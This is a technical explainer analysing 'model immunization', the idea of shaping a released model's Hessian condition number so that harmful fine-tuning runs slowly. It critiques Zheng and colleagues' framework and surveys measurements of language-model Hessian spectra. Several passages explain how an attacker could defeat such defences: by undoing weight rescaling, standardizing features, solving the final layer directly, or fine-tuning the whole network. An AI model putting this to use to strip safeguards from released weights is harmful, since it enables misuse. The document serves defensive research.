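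In neural networks, curvature can change in this way without a change of coordinates. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, studied networks of rectifiers, units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If we multiply all the weights entering a layer of rectifiers by a positive number α and divide all the weights leaving it by α, the network computes the same function, but the gradient and Hessian of the loss change. The new Hessian is DHD, where H is the original Hessian and D is a diagonal matrix with entries 1/α for the incoming weights and α for the outgoing ones.

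A tiny network shows the effect. Suppose it has two separate rectifiers, each with one incoming and one outgoing weight, and that both should output 1 for an input of 1. With positive weights, the loss is

½(w₁w₂ − 1)² + ½(w₃w₄ − 1)²

When all four weights are 1, the loss is zero and the two non-zero eigenvalues are both 2, so κ = 1 if we ignore the zero eigenvalues. Setting w₁ to 10 and w₂ to 0.1 doesn't change any output, but it raises one eigenvalue to about 100 and κ to about 50.

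Dinh and colleagues proved that, at any minimum with a non-zero Hessian, a rectifier network's weights can be rescaled to make the Hessian's largest eigenvalue arbitrarily large without changing the function the network computes. In deeper networks, such rescaling can make many eigenvalues large at once. Most language models today use other activation functions, but their weights can still be rescaled in similar ways. For example, multiplying an attention layer's value matrix by a non-zero constant and dividing its output projection matrix by the same constant leaves the layer's output unchanged.

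Dinh and colleagues challenged the belief, held by many researchers, that flat minima generalize better than sharp ones, meaning that they perform better on new data. They argued that two settings of the weights that compute the same function must generalize equally well, however different their sharpness, so flatness means little unless one specifies the parametrization.

One response was to define flatness so that rescaling cannot affect it, as *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) proposes. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) maintains that there is still a strong basis for favoring flat minima, but reports that both sharp and flat models can generalize perfectly on synthetic tasks.

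The objection applies differently to training speed because rescaling changes how gradient descent runs, even though it leaves the function, and therefore generalization, unchanged. In the tiny network, the change to w₁ and w₂ lowers the largest stable learning rate near the minimum from 1 to about 0.02, so a small error in w₃w₄ shrinks by at most about 4% per step. A measure that rescaling cannot affect would miss this slowdown. The ordinary κ is therefore more relevant for an attacker who runs plain gradient descent on the weights exactly as released.

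However, the attacker can change the released weights before fine-tuning. Dividing w₁ by 10 and multiplying w₂ by 10 restores the original curvature without any training. Whether an attacker can find the corresponding change in a large model depends on how the defender produced the curvature, but a high κ that comes only from such rescaling offers little protection.

Nonlinear changes of coordinates can alter the Hessian further by adding a term that contains the gradient. This term disappears only where the gradient is zero. A released model is normally not at a minimum of the harmful loss, so the term would be present in the case that interests a defender.

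### What the bounds can prove

The standard convergence theorem gives only an upper bound on the remaining error, so it cannot prove that training is slow. Lower bounds can, but the classical ones are proved for a worst-case function. *Why Momentum Really Works* presents an example based on a function that the mathematician Yurii Nesterov called "the worst function in the world". Its parameters form a long chain, and each component of the gradient depends only on the corresponding parameter and its immediate neighbors. If all the parameters start at zero, only the first can change in the first step and only the first two in the second, so after k steps every parameter beyond the k-th is still zero. For a long enough chain, the largest error after k steps is at least ((√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1))^k times the largest initial error.

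The argument covers gradient descent, momentum and methods that scale each coordinate separately, including Adam, whatever their settings. A large κ therefore does imply slow convergence on this function. But the function is another worst case, and ½(100x² + y²), for example, has no such chain. The bound also does not rule out rewriting the problem in coordinates with a smaller κ.

Knowing every eigenvalue gives a better estimate of convergence speed than the condition number alone, but still not an exact one. Carson and colleagues describe a sharper bound for conjugate gradient that uses the whole spectrum. For any given matrix and number of steps, some starting point makes the method exactly as slow as this bound allows, but the method may be much faster from the actual starting point.

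A proof of slowness for one particular model has to use its own starting point. On a quadratic, such a proof is easy to write down if the attacker uses gradient descent with a constant learning rate below 2/λmax. Let s_i be the excess loss that eigenvector i holds at release. Wherever λ_i is less than half of λmax, each step leaves more than a fraction 1 − 2λ_i/λmax of the error, so after t steps

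L(θ_t) − L* ≥ Σ s_i (1 − 2λ_i/λmax)^(2t)

where the sum covers only those flatter directions. From (0.1, 10), the inequality shows that removing 99% of the loss takes at least 114 steps, close to the 116 that the best constant learning rate needs. From (1, 1), it does not rule out success in one step, because the flat direction holds less than 1% of the loss to begin with.

If the attacker adds momentum, the inequality no longer holds, and the attack takes only 21 steps from (0.1, 10). For a neural network, the inequality would also require the curvature to stay roughly constant during the attack. Nguyen and colleagues derive lower bounds for a wider class of functions, and these bounds depend on the size of the gradient as well as κ. In the quadratic case, the defender would need to know the amounts s_i for the attacker's dataset, but the attacker may not choose that dataset until after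 the release.

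## Defining a resistant model by its condition number

The formulas for a quadratic loss are exact for a linear model trained with a squared loss, because the Hessian is then the same at every setting of the weights. Zheng and colleagues use this case to define an immunized model precisely. Immunization began with text-to-image models. In *IMMA*, Zheng and Yeh (2023) changed a model's weights so that simulated fine-tuning on an unwanted concept, such as an artist's style, would end with as high a loss as possible. They showed that the method could work in practice but did not define an immunized model or explain when one can exist.

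### A linear model and a limited attacker

The model has a feature extractor and a final layer. The feature extractor multiplies each input x, a list of d numbers, by a d × d matrix to produce d features. The final layer, with weights w, combines these features into a prediction. In this setting, θ denotes only the d × d matrix.

The attacker can only do linear probing, which means keeping θ frozen and training a new final layer on the harmful data. If the rows of X_H are the harmful inputs and Y contains the targets, the attacker minimizes

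L(w) = ½‖X_Hθw − Y‖²

The gradient with respect to w is θᵀX_Hᵀ(X_Hθw − Y). Differentiating again gives the Hessian:

θᵀX_HᵀX_Hθ = θᵀK_Hθ, where K_H = X_HᵀX_H

Zheng and colleagues call K_H the data covariance matrix, which measures how much the harmful inputs vary in each direction. They leave out the factor ½, which doubles the Hessian but doesn't affect κ. The benign task in their framework is the pre-training task. Its data have covariance matrix K_P, and its Hessian is θᵀK_Pθ. Below, κ_H(θ) and κ_P(θ) are the condition numbers of the harmful and pre-training Hessians.

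The defender chooses θ, which appears in both Hessians, so any change meant to slow the attacker also affects the benign task. Neither Hessian contains the targets Y. κ_H is therefore a property of the harmful inputs, and a harmless task with the same inputs has the same condition number.

### Three conditions

Zheng and colleagues call a model immunized if its feature extractor θ meets three conditions:

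- **Harder harmful probing:** κ_H(θ) ≫ κ_H(I), where I is the identity matrix. Training on the features must be much worse conditioned than training on the raw inputs.
- **No harder benign probing:** κ_P(θ) ≤ κ_P(I).
- **Preserved performance:** the best pre-training loss with θ frozen must be close to the best loss achievable when θ can change too.

The definition sets no threshold for "much worse". The performance condition holds whenever θ is invertible, because a final layer w on the features makes the same predictions as a final layer θw on the raw inputs.

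The same argument applies to the attacker, who can eventually reach the same harmful loss as on the raw inputs, so immunizing a linear model only delays the attack. An attacker who has the weights can also avoid the delay by ignoring θ and training on the raw inputs, where the condition number is again κ_H(I). This is less attractive with a deep network, because discarding the feature extractor would discard most of what the network learned in pre-training.

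### When the two tasks can be separated

Immunization is impossible if K_H is a multiple of K_P, because the Hessians θᵀK_Hθ and θᵀK_Pθ are then multiples of each other for every θ, so the two tasks always have the same κ.

For example, suppose the covariances are K_P = diag(100, 1) for the benign task and K_H = diag(2, 1) for the harmful one, where diag lists the diagonal entries of a diagonal matrix. Let θ = diag(0.1, 1), which divides the first input by ten. The benign Hessian becomes diag(1, 1), so its κ falls from 100 on the raw inputs to 1. The harmful Hessian becomes diag(0.02, 1), so its κ rises from 2 to 50. Shrinking the first input evened out the benign data, which had varied far more in that input than in the second, but it made the harmful data uneven because they had varied by similar amounts in both inputs.

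| Feature extractor | κ, benign task, K_P = diag(100, 1) | κ, harmful task, K_H = diag(2, 1) | κ, another user's task, diag(1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (θ = I) | 100 | 2 | 1 |
| θ = diag(0.1, 1) | 1 | 50 | 100 |
| θ = diag(0.1, 10) | 100 | 5,000 | 10,000 |

Both choices of θ meet the definition, and diag(0.1, 10) raises the harmful κ to 5,000 while leaving the benign κ unchanged. However, the last column shows that a user with harmless data that vary equally in both inputs gets a worse condition number than the attacker. The definition allows this because pre-training is the only benign task it covers.

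The data also limit how far the two tasks can be separated. For any direction v in the input space, compare the harmful variation vᵀK_Hv with the benign variation vᵀK_Pv, and let r_max and r_min be the largest and smallest values of their ratio. Then for every invertible θ,

κ_H(θ) ≤ (r_max / r_min) κ_P(θ)

This is because a Hessian's largest and smallest eigenvalues are its largest and smallest curvatures over all directions. Replacing K_P by K_H multiplies each of these curvatures by a number between r_min and r_max. In the example, the ratio is 0.02 for the first input and 1 for the second, so κ_H can be at most 50 times κ_P. Both extractors in the table reach this limit. A defender who wants to raise κ_H further has to worsen the benign task's conditioning too.

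Zheng and colleagues explain the limits of immunization in terms of the angles between singular vectors. They write that no θ can simultaneously maximize κ_H and minimize κ_P if the singular vectors of K_P and K_H, sorted by singular value, are perfectly aligned. The vectors in the example are perfectly aligned, because both matrices have their larger singular value on the first axis. Yet θ = diag(0.1, 1) reduces the benign κ to its minimum and multiplies the harmful κ by 25.

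The remark is literally true, but only because κ_H has no maximum, so a defender can always raise it by shrinking one direction further, at the expense of the benign task. The remark is not a valid test of whether immunization is possible. That depends on whether the ratio of harmful to benign variation differs between directions, and it can differ even when the singular vectors coincide. The benign data must also have some unevenness for θ to remove or rearrange. If K_P is the identity matrix, the benign κ is already 1, and no θ that keeps it at 1 can raise the harmful κ.

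### An error in the singular value formula

The emphasis on angles comes from Proposition 3.2 of the paper, which gives the singular values of the Hessian θᵀKθ as

σ_i = Σ_j (σ_{θ,i} (u_iᵀq_j) √γ_j)²

Here σ_{θ,i} and u_i are the i-th singular value and left singular vector of θ, and γ_j and q_j are the j-th singular value and vector of K. The sum simplifies to σ_{θ,i}² u_iᵀKu_i.

The appendix proof writes the Hessian as VMMᵀVᵀ, where the columns of V are the right singular vectors of θ and M has the entries σ_{θ,i}(u_iᵀq_j)√γ_j. This step is correct, so the Hessian has the same eigenvalues as MMᵀ. The proof then divides each row of M by its length and treats the result as an orthonormal matrix. But rows of length one need not be perpendicular, so MMᵀ need not be diagonal. The formula gives the diagonal entries of MMᵀ, which are its eigenvalues only if the off-diagonal entries are zero. For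 an invertible θ, that happens when the left singular vectors of θ are also eigenvectors of K, as in the diagonal example above.

The formula fails for the matrix K with rows (5, 4) and (4, 5) and θ = diag(2, 1). The Hessian then has rows (20, 8) and (8, 5). The formula gives its diagonal entries, 20 and 5, as the singular values, so κ = 4. The true values are about 23.5 and 1.5, so κ is about 15.3. Diagonal entries always lie between the smallest and largest eigenvalues, so the formula can understate κ for an invertible Hessian but never overstate it.

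Zheng and colleagues' ICML slides repeat the formula and the explanation based on relative angles. The mistake does not affect their algorithm or experiments, because both use the Hessian itself.

### Two regularizers

To find a suitable θ, Zheng and colleagues add two terms, called regularizers, to the pre-training loss. One lowers the benign κ and the other raises the harmful κ.

Adding κ itself would be simpler, but *(Almost) Smooth Sailing* (Nenov, Haider and Balazs, 2024) points out that κ jumps when a singular value reaches zero. For the matrix diag(1, ε), κ is 1/ε when ε is small, but 1 when ε is zero. Minimizing κ could therefore produce a matrix that discards almost all of its input. The regularizer for lowering κ comes from the same paper, which aimed to make networks less sensitive to noise.

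Their regularizer, for a matrix S whose smaller dimension is p, is

R_well(S) = ½(σ_max² − average of all p values of σ_i²)

It is never negative, and for a non-zero matrix it is zero only if all p singular values are equal. A gradient step with learning rate η multiplies the largest singular value by 1 − η(1 − 1/p) and every other one by 1 + η/p. The largest shrinks while the rest grow, so κ falls if the step is small enough.

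Zheng and colleagues designed the counterpart that raises κ:

R_ill(S) = 1 / [½(average of the k non-zero values of σ_i² − σ_min²)]

Minimizing R_ill widens the gap between the smallest non-zero singular value and the average. Each gradient step shrinks the smallest value and enlarges all the others by a common factor, so κ rises. For S = diag(3, 1), one step on R_well with η = 0.1 gives diag(2.85, 1.05) and lowers κ from 3 to 2.71. One step on R_ill with η = 0.4 gives diag(3.15, 0.95) and raises κ from 3 to 3.32. The guarantees also require the largest singular value to be unique for R_well and the smallest to be unique for R_ill.

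R_ill does not measure κ, because doubling every entry of S divides R_ill by four but leaves κ unchanged. The guarantee covers the direction in which κ moves at each step, but not how far it will go.

In immunization, S is the Hessian θᵀKθ, but the defender can change only θ. An ordinary gradient step on θ would generally rotate the Hessian's eigenvectors, making the step's effect on κ hard to predict. Zheng and colleagues therefore multiply the gradient by K⁻¹. The update becomes θ_new = θ(I − 2ηG), where G is the regularizer's gradient with respect to the Hessian. G has the same eigenvectors as the Hessian, so the step only rescales the Hessian's eigenvalues.

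This preserves the guarantee for small steps, but the paper's theorem for the benign task allows steps that are too large. If the benign Hessian has eigenvalues 2 and 1, the theorem allows any η below about 0.414. With η = 0.1, the eigenvalues become 1.28 and 1.21, and κ falls from 2 to 1.06. With η = 0.4, they become 0.08 and 1.96, and κ rises to 24.5 because the step shrinks the larger eigenvalue far below the other.

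Even with small steps, the guarantees hold only for each regularizer on its own. Each step of the algorithm adds together three changes to θ, one from the pre-training loss, one from R_well on the benign Hessian and one from R_ill on the harmful Hessian. A change that flattens a direction for the harmful task may also flatten it for the benign task, and the pre-training loss can move θ in another direction. When K_H = K_P, the two regularizers push the same condition number in opposite directions, so they cannot both succeed. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees may not combine and rely on tuning to balance the terms. Across their experiments, the weight on R_ill ranged from 2 million to 300 million, and the weight on R_well from one millionth to 100. In one set of experiments they also replaced plain gradient descent with Adam, which the guarantees do not cover.

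### Results on linear models

The main measure in the experiments is the relative immunization ratio, or RIR:

RIR = [κ_H(θ) / κ_H(I)] ÷ [κ_P(θ) / κ_P(I)]

The relative immunization ratio (RIR) is the factor by which the feature extractor multiplies the harmful κ, divided by the factor by which it multiplies the benign κ. A successful immunization should have an RIR far above 1. In the two-input example, θ = diag(0.1, 1) and θ = diag(0.1, 10) both have an RIR of 2,500, although the harmful κ is 50 with the first and 5,000 with the second. The RIR therefore measures how well a method separates the two tasks, not how hard it makes the harmful one for an attacker.

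The regression experiment used a public dataset of house sales with 79 inputs per house. The "harmful" task was to predict the sale price of houses in one type of residential zone, and the benign task was to predict the lot size of the other houses. The classification experiment used MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digit images. Each digit defined a two-way classification task, and pairing each task with every other gave 90 combinations of a harmful and a benign task.

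Zheng and colleagues compared their method with minimizing R_ill alone, an adaptation of IMMA, and direct optimization of κ, which minimizes the benign κ minus the harmful κ.

| Method | House prices: harmful κ multiplied by | Benign κ multiplied by | RIR | MNIST: harmful κ multiplied by | Benign κ multiplied by | RIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R_ill alone | 90.0 | 72.4 | 1.2 | 14.8 | 8.7 | 1.9 |
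| IMMA | 7.1 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| Direct optimization of κ | 1.5 | 0.016 | 92.6 | 3.2 | 0.76 | 69.7 |
| Both regularizers | 18.9 | 0.053 | 356 | 6.3 | 0.15 | 70.0 |

The RIR figures are averages of ratios from separate runs, so they can differ from the ratio of the averages beside them.

Raising the harmful κ is easier than raising it without also raising the benign κ. R_ill alone raised the harmful κ the most in both experiments, but it raised the benign κ almost as much on house prices and more than half as much on MNIST. Using both regularizers separated the tasks best. On MNIST, direct optimization of κ had almost the same average RIR as the two regularizers together, but its standard deviation was 54, compared with about 3 for theirs. The two regularizers together succeeded on all 90 pairs, direct optimization on 58, and IMMA on one.

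The RIR of 356 on house prices combines a roughly 19-fold rise in the harmful κ with a roughly 19-fold fall in the benign κ, so it does not mean that the attacker needs 356 times as many steps. For direct optimization of κ, nearly all of the RIR of 92.6 came from making the benign task easier, and the harmful κ rose by only half. A 19-fold increase in κ could slow gradient descent with a constant learning rate by a factor of about 19, but momentum would reduce that to a little over 4. On MNIST, the corresponding factors are about 6 without momentum and 2.5 with it.

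The attacker's slowdown also depends on the harmful targets, which don't affect κ. In the two-input example with θ = diag(0.1, 1), the harmful κ is 50 whatever the targets are. Suppose the attacker starts from w = 0 with a learning rate of 1/λmax. If the targets depend equally on both raw inputs, removing 99% of the excess loss takes 104 steps, compared with 3 on the raw inputs. If they depend only on the second input, it takes one step, compared with 4 on the raw inputs, so immunization has made the attack faster.

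For house prices, Zheng and colleagues also measured convergence speed directly by training the final layer and tracking its squared distance from the best weights. Their method slowed convergence on the harmful task and sped it up on the benign one, with a stronger effect than optimizing κ directly. R_ill alone and IMMA slowed both tasks. The methods rank in the same order as they do by RIR, which supports the theory in the setting for which they derived it.

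This test used exact line search, which chooses the step length that reduces the loss most at every step, because a naive step size would not reveal the difference in κ. The distance to the best weights is also a strict measure of progress, because the loss can fall close to its minimum while this distance is still large.

### Results on deep networks

Zheng and colleagues then applied the method to two image classifiers, ResNet18 and ViT, for which the linear theory no longer holds. ResNet18 is a small convolutional network, and ViT is a vision transformer, with an architecture similar to that of language models. The benign task was classifying images from ImageNet, a large dataset on which both networks had already trained. The harmful task was either telling apart 196 models of car, using the Stanford Cars dataset, or guessing the country where a photograph was taken, using Country211.

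They changed only the last two convolutional blocks of ResNet18 and the last block of ViT. To compute the condition numbers, they replaced X_Hθ with the network's features for the harmful images, and they used the original network as the baseline for the immunized one instead of the raw pixels.

| Network and harmful dataset | Harmful κ multiplied by | Benign κ multiplied by | RIR | ImageNet accuracy, before → after |
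|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Cars | 2.4 | 0.70 | 3.5 | 68.24% → 62.36% |
| ResNet18, Country211 | 3.3 | 0.40 | 8.7 | 68.24% → 65.01% |
| ViT, Cars | 7.9 | 0.32 | 34.5 | 81.78% → 82.79% |
| ViT, Country211 | 20.9 | 0.70 | 41.3 | 81.78% → 83.17% |

The method had the highest RIR in all four settings. Direct optimization of κ came second in all four, with an RIR of 26.4 on ViT with Cars but only about 1.5 on ResNet18 with either dataset. IMMA's RIR was below 1 in every setting, which means it left the harmful task better conditioned relative to the benign one than before.

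The effects are much smaller than with linear models, especially on ResNet18. By the standard estimate, multiplying the harmful κ by 2.4 would make a constant-rate attack on Cars take at most about 2.4 times as long, and ResNet18 lost almost six percentage points of ImageNet accuracy. A nonlinear feature extractor can lose information, so the performance condition no longer holds automatically. Every other method also lowered ResNet18's accuracy, so part of the loss probably comes from the additional training rather than from these two regularizers. ViT's accuracy rose by at least one point, so immunization does not have to damage the benign task.

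### How far the evidence reaches

A high RIR shows that the optimization worked, but it doesn't show that an attacker will learn more slowly, because the RIR is calculated from the same condition numbers that the regularizers change. For the deep networks, Zheng and colleagues also used the RIR, together with test accuracy, to decide when to stop training.

For the deep networks, even the condition numbers are uncertain. Because of memory limits, Zheng and colleagues computed κ on 20 random groups of 100 images and averaged the results. ResNet18 produces 512 features per image and ViT 768. A matrix built from 100 images has at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues, so at least 412 of ResNet18's 512 eigenvalues are zero in each group, and the calculation leaves them out. With only one image per group, κ would be 1 for any network.

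When an attacker trains on thousands of car images, many more of the Hessian's 512 directions can matter than with 100 images. Each group of 100 images mixes these directions, so a single very flat direction could determine κ for the full dataset but hardly affect the group's value. The reported ratios may still reflect a real change in the spread of the features, but they are not estimates of the attacker's κ. In addition, the feature matrix is the Hessian only for a squared loss. Classifiers usually train with cross-entropy, whose Hessian also depends on the predicted probabilities.

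The only direct evidence on speed for the deep networks comes from Stanford Cars. Zheng and colleagues trained a new final layer on each immunized network and plotted its test accuracy during training. Accuracy was lowest with their method on both ResNet18 and ViT, as the theory predicts. They did not publish these curves for Country211, where the RIR was higher.

Low accuracy after a fixed amount of training could mean either that the final layer learns slowly or that the features no longer contain enough information to tell cars apart. With an invertible linear extractor, only slow learning is possible. With ResNet18, the drop in ImageNet accuracy makes some loss of information plausible. Training each final layer until it stopped improving would separate the two explanations. Either might help a defender, but only slow learning would support the condition number as the reason for the low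 accuracy.

The attacker in these experiments also does not use some easy ways to train faster. Newton's method is impractical for a model with billions of parameters, but with squared loss, a final layer on 512 features has only a 512 × 512 Hessian for each output. A laptop can invert this matrix and find the best final layer without gradient descent. A simpler method is to divide each feature by its standard deviation, a routine step before linear probing. In the two-input example, if the inputs average zero, this turns the harmful Hessian diag(0.02, 1) into a multiple of the identity and reduces κ from 50 to 1. Scaling would help less with correlated features, but the attacker could remove the correlations too.

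Later researchers have questioned whether the protection lasts under other conditions. *Model Immunization by Trapping Harmful Finetuning* (NeurIPS 2025) argues that a high condition number does not guarantee lasting immunization. It introduces a measure based on the outcome of fine-tuning, and its own method outperforms methods that rely on curvature alone on that measure. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, tested four immunization methods, including this one, and found that protection weakened substantially when the attacker departed from the setup the defender had assumed.

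Linear probing is a narrow form of attack. An attacker who fine-tunes the whole network changes the feature extractor at every step, so the features' condition number at release describes only one part of a much larger Hessian. Attackers usually fine-tune language models this way, and Nguyen and colleagues later extended the condition number approach to these models. Nobody can compute the smallest eigenvalue of a language model's full Hessian exactly.

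## What the Hessian of a language model looks like

A language model's Hessian is too large to write out, but researchers can study it by multiplying it by vectors. Their findings so far raise doubts about whether language models have a well-defined κ.

### Measuring curvature without the matrix

The product Hv gives the change in the gradient when the weights move in direction v. Two ordinary gradient computations approximate it, with ε a small step:

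Hv ≈ [∇L(θ + εv) − ∇L(θ − εv)] / 2ε

Power iteration repeatedly multiplies a random vector by H. Each multiplication scales the vector's component along each eigenvector by that eigenvector's eigenvalue, so the vector soon points along the eigenvector whose eigenvalue is largest in absolute value. This usually gives the sharpness, but not the rest of the spectrum.

The Lanczos method also uses the intermediate vectors. Each step multiplies the latest vector by H and subtracts the parts of the result that lie along earlier vectors, leaving a new direction perpendicular to them. After m steps, H restricted to these m directions is a small m × m matrix whose eigenvalues are easy to compute. The largest of these quickly approach the largest eigenvalues of H. Each of the others represents a group of neighboring eigenvalues of H, and the method also estimates the size of each group.

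Small eigenvalues are the hardest to resolve because every multiplication by H shrinks the flat directions relative to the steep ones. Meterez and colleagues estimate, as a rule of thumb, that m Lanczos steps resolve eigenvalues down to about λmax/m². Ten steps therefore cover a hundredfold range, and 1,200 steps cover a range of about 1.4 million. Confirming a κ of 100 million would take around 10,000 steps. Conjugate gradient, a closely related method for minimizing a quadratic loss, also needs on the order of √κ steps, so measuring κ can take about as much computation as minimizing the loss.

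When the Hessian has negative eigenvalues, the eigenvalues closest to zero lie in the middle of the spectrum. This makes them harder to estimate, because the Lanczos method finds the two ends first. Meterez and colleagues estimate that this halves the effective number of steps, which by their rule cuts the range to a quarter.

The method also needs a lot of memory, because rounding errors make it inaccurate after about 100 steps unless it stores all the earlier vectors and corrects new ones against them. For Meterez and colleagues' model, which has 168 million parameters in total, 1,200 vectors took up about 750 gigabytes across 16 high-end GPUs. The same procedure would need about 38 terabytes for an eight-billion-parameter model. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026) reports that most studies of sharpness have used networks with around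 ten million parameters. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) uses an indirect estimate of sharpness for larger models, after checking it against the true value on a model with 14 million parameters.

### A tail with no visible end

Meterez and colleagues trained their model on three billion tokens of web text, at batch sizes of 1, 64 and 1,024 sequences. They estimated the spectrum after 10%, 50% and 100% of training, for both the Hessian and the Gauss-Newton matrix G. The two are related by

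H = G + a term proportional to the errors in the model's outputs

G is the curvature the loss would have if the model's outputs depended linearly on its weights. For the standard language-model loss, G has no negative eigenvalues.

They resolved the spectrum over about six orders of magnitude. At the two smaller batch sizes, the spectrum has a head with roughly as many eigenvalues as the vocabulary has tokens (8,192), mostly in the final layer, which produces the token probabilities. A long tail follows the head and obeys a power law, with the i-th largest eigenvalue roughly proportional to i^(−α). The exponent α is about 0.96 for the Gauss-Newton matrix and 0.65 for the Hessian. At α = 0.96, the ten-millionth eigenvalue is about 80 times smaller than the hundred-thousandth. No gap in the tail separates small eigenvalues from those that are effectively zero.

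The measurements partly show how much Adam flattens the curvature. Dividing by Adam's preconditioner changes the head of the spectrum but only rescales the tail by a constant factor. Adam may therefore help an attacker with a few unusually steep directions, but it does little to even out the millions of flatter ones. At the largest batch size, the preconditioner created extreme new eigenvalues, both positive and negative. Meterez and colleagues suspect that these come from neurons that are almost never active. The gradients for these neurons are nearly always zero, so Adam divides by a number close to zero.

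They also estimated how the excess loss is distributed across the preconditioned eigenvectors at the end of training. The excess loss along the i-th eigenvector falls only as i^(−β), with β between 0.1 and 0.2 for the Gauss-Newton matrix and between 0.3 and 0.6 for the Hessian. If this held across the first ten million eigenvectors, the first 10,000 would account for only about 0.2% to 6% of the excess loss. Most of the loss remaining late in pretraining therefore seems to lie in flat directions. The harmful loss could be distributed quite differently at release, because pretraining has already reduced its own loss along the steep directions but has not been minimizing the harmful loss.

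### Directions that curve downward

The Hessian of the loss ½(100x² − y²) has eigenvalues 100 and −1. Under the definition based on singular values, its κ is 100, the same as for the valley ½(100x² + y²). But this loss has no minimum, because it decreases without bound as y moves away from zero. With η = 0.01, each step of gradient descent moves y 1% farther from zero, and any other positive learning rate would also move it away. κ can't describe the speed of convergence here because there is no minimum to converge to.

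Directions of negative curvature are normal in language models. *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 pretraining runs of models with 43 million to 787 million parameters. It found negative curvature throughout, although after the first phase of training the most negative eigenvalue was usually less than a tenth the size of the largest positive one. Even this much negative curvature makes the quadratic approximation diverge at every learning rate, while the real training run stays stable.

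Meterez and colleagues found stronger negative curvature. Under Adam's preconditioner, the negative eigenvalues were as large in magnitude as the positive ones at a batch size of 64 and considerably larger at 1,024. The teams used different training settings (for example, only Cai and colleagues used weight decay), so these results don't necessarily conflict.

Cai and colleagues also point out a bias in the usual measurements, which use a single small batch of data. Suppose one batch has the Hessian diag(3, −1) and another has diag(−1, 3). Each has a smallest eigenvalue of −1, but their average is diag(1, 1), which has no negative curvature and a κ of 1. The smallest eigenvalue of a batch's Hessian is on average no higher than that of the full-data Hessian, and often much lower.

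The evidence is weaker for models of the size people release. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, estimated the spectrum of OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open-weight model on Wikipedia text and found very large negative eigenvalues. They ran only ten Lanczos steps, on sequences of 64 tokens, without correcting for the Lanczos vectors' loss of perpendicularity, and they call the result only indicative. By the m² rule, ten steps can't resolve eigenvalues much below a hundredth of the largest, so the result is evidence of strong negative curvature but doesn't provide an estimate of κ.

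In their tests on a smaller model, Pythia-160M, the method was sensitive to the step ε. Clear outlying eigenvalues appeared for ε between 0.0001 and 0.001, but at 0.00001 and at 0.01 the estimated spectrum looked like that of a random matrix. Rounding errors dominate the difference between the two gradients when ε is too small, and the curvature changes over the step when ε is too large. Increasing the amount of data 30-fold hardly changed the spectrum.

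Measuring each layer separately can understate the Hessian's condition number κ, because it ignores the curvature between layers and so treats the Hessian as block-diagonal. For example, the matrix with rows (5, 4) and (4, 5) has a κ of 9, even though each diagonal entry on its own has a κ of 1.

Granziol and Juarev tested the shortcut by multiplying the Hessian by a random vector, with and without the interactions between layers. For a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters, the average relative error was 0.94, and the cosine similarity between the two results was 0.31, where 1 would mean the same direction. For a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek model fine-tuned on code, the similarity was close to zero and the relative error was 1.21, higher than the error of 1 that would result from assuming no curvature. Rounding noise may explain part of the DeepSeek result, because the two products differed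 by about 0.004, and Granziol and Juarev expect errors of around 0.01 in low-precision arithmetic.

### What a reported κ depends on

A language model's Hessian has negative eigenvalues and a tail of eigenvalues approaching zero, so any finite condition number κ depends on which eigenvalues one excludes.

The most direct decision is where to cut off small eigenvalues. If the i-th eigenvalue is proportional to 1/i, which is close to the measured Gauss-Newton tail, keeping everything above a thousandth of the largest eigenvalue gives κ = 1,000, and keeping everything above a millionth gives κ = 1,000,000. κ is then the reciprocal of the cutoff. The number of Lanczos steps can impose a cutoff unintentionally, because it limits how small an eigenvalue the method can resolve.

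Replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix removes the negative eigenvalues but not the zero eigenvalues. If an attacker used 100 examples with 200-token answers on a model with a 128,000-token vocabulary, the Gauss-Newton matrix could have at most about 2.6 billion non-zero eigenvalues. In an eight-billion-parameter model, more than five billion eigenvalues would then be exactly zero, and adding examples would change that number. The κ of a harmful loss therefore depends on the size of the attacker's dataset as well as its content.

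G may also approximate the Hessian least accurately where a defender needs it, on compliant answers to harmful requests. The term that G omits is proportional to the errors in the model's outputs, so it is small when the model gives the target text a high probability. A model that refuses harmful requests gives a low probability to at least the opening of a compliant answer, so the omitted term may be large there. Some immunization researchers use the size of the gradient instead of the smallest eigenvalue.

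### How long the quadratic model lasts

Even a well-defined κ describes the curvature at only one point. Meterez and colleagues tested how long such a description stays accurate during training. At every tenth of the training run, they replaced the loss with its quadratic approximation and trained on that for another tenth of the run, with the same optimizer and learning rates. They then evaluated the weights on the true loss. The table gives the share of the training run over which the quadratic approximation predicted the decrease in loss to within 10%. This share can be at most 10%, because each test lasted a tenth of the run.

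| Batch size | Starting at 10% of training | 50% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 5.5% | 9.0% |
| 64 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.9% | 5.2% | 8.4% |
| 1,024 | 0.3% | 1.9% | 4.8% | 6.5% | 10.0% |

In the first half of training, the quadratic approximation fails almost immediately, but near the end it can hold for nearly the whole test. The approximation uses the Gauss-Newton matrix because the full Hessian has negative eigenvalues, which would send the predicted loss toward minus infinity.

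This result is about pretraining, but it is mildly encouraging for predicting fine-tuning from curvature, because fine-tuning starts from a finished model and a tenth of this run is 300 million tokens, far more than most harmful fine-tuning uses. But the late success came while the learning rate was falling toward a tenth of its peak. When Meterez and colleagues kept the learning rate constant, the quadratic version tracked training very poorly. An attacker chooses a new learning rate and switches to a different loss.

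Studies of fine-tuning suggest some caution about the quadratic approximation. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) measures the pretraining loss along the line from a base model to a version fine-tuned to classify news articles. The approximation is accurate for small movements along this line, but for large ones the true loss is substantially higher than it predicts. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) likewise warns that fine-tuning may move the weights so far that higher-order terms dominate.

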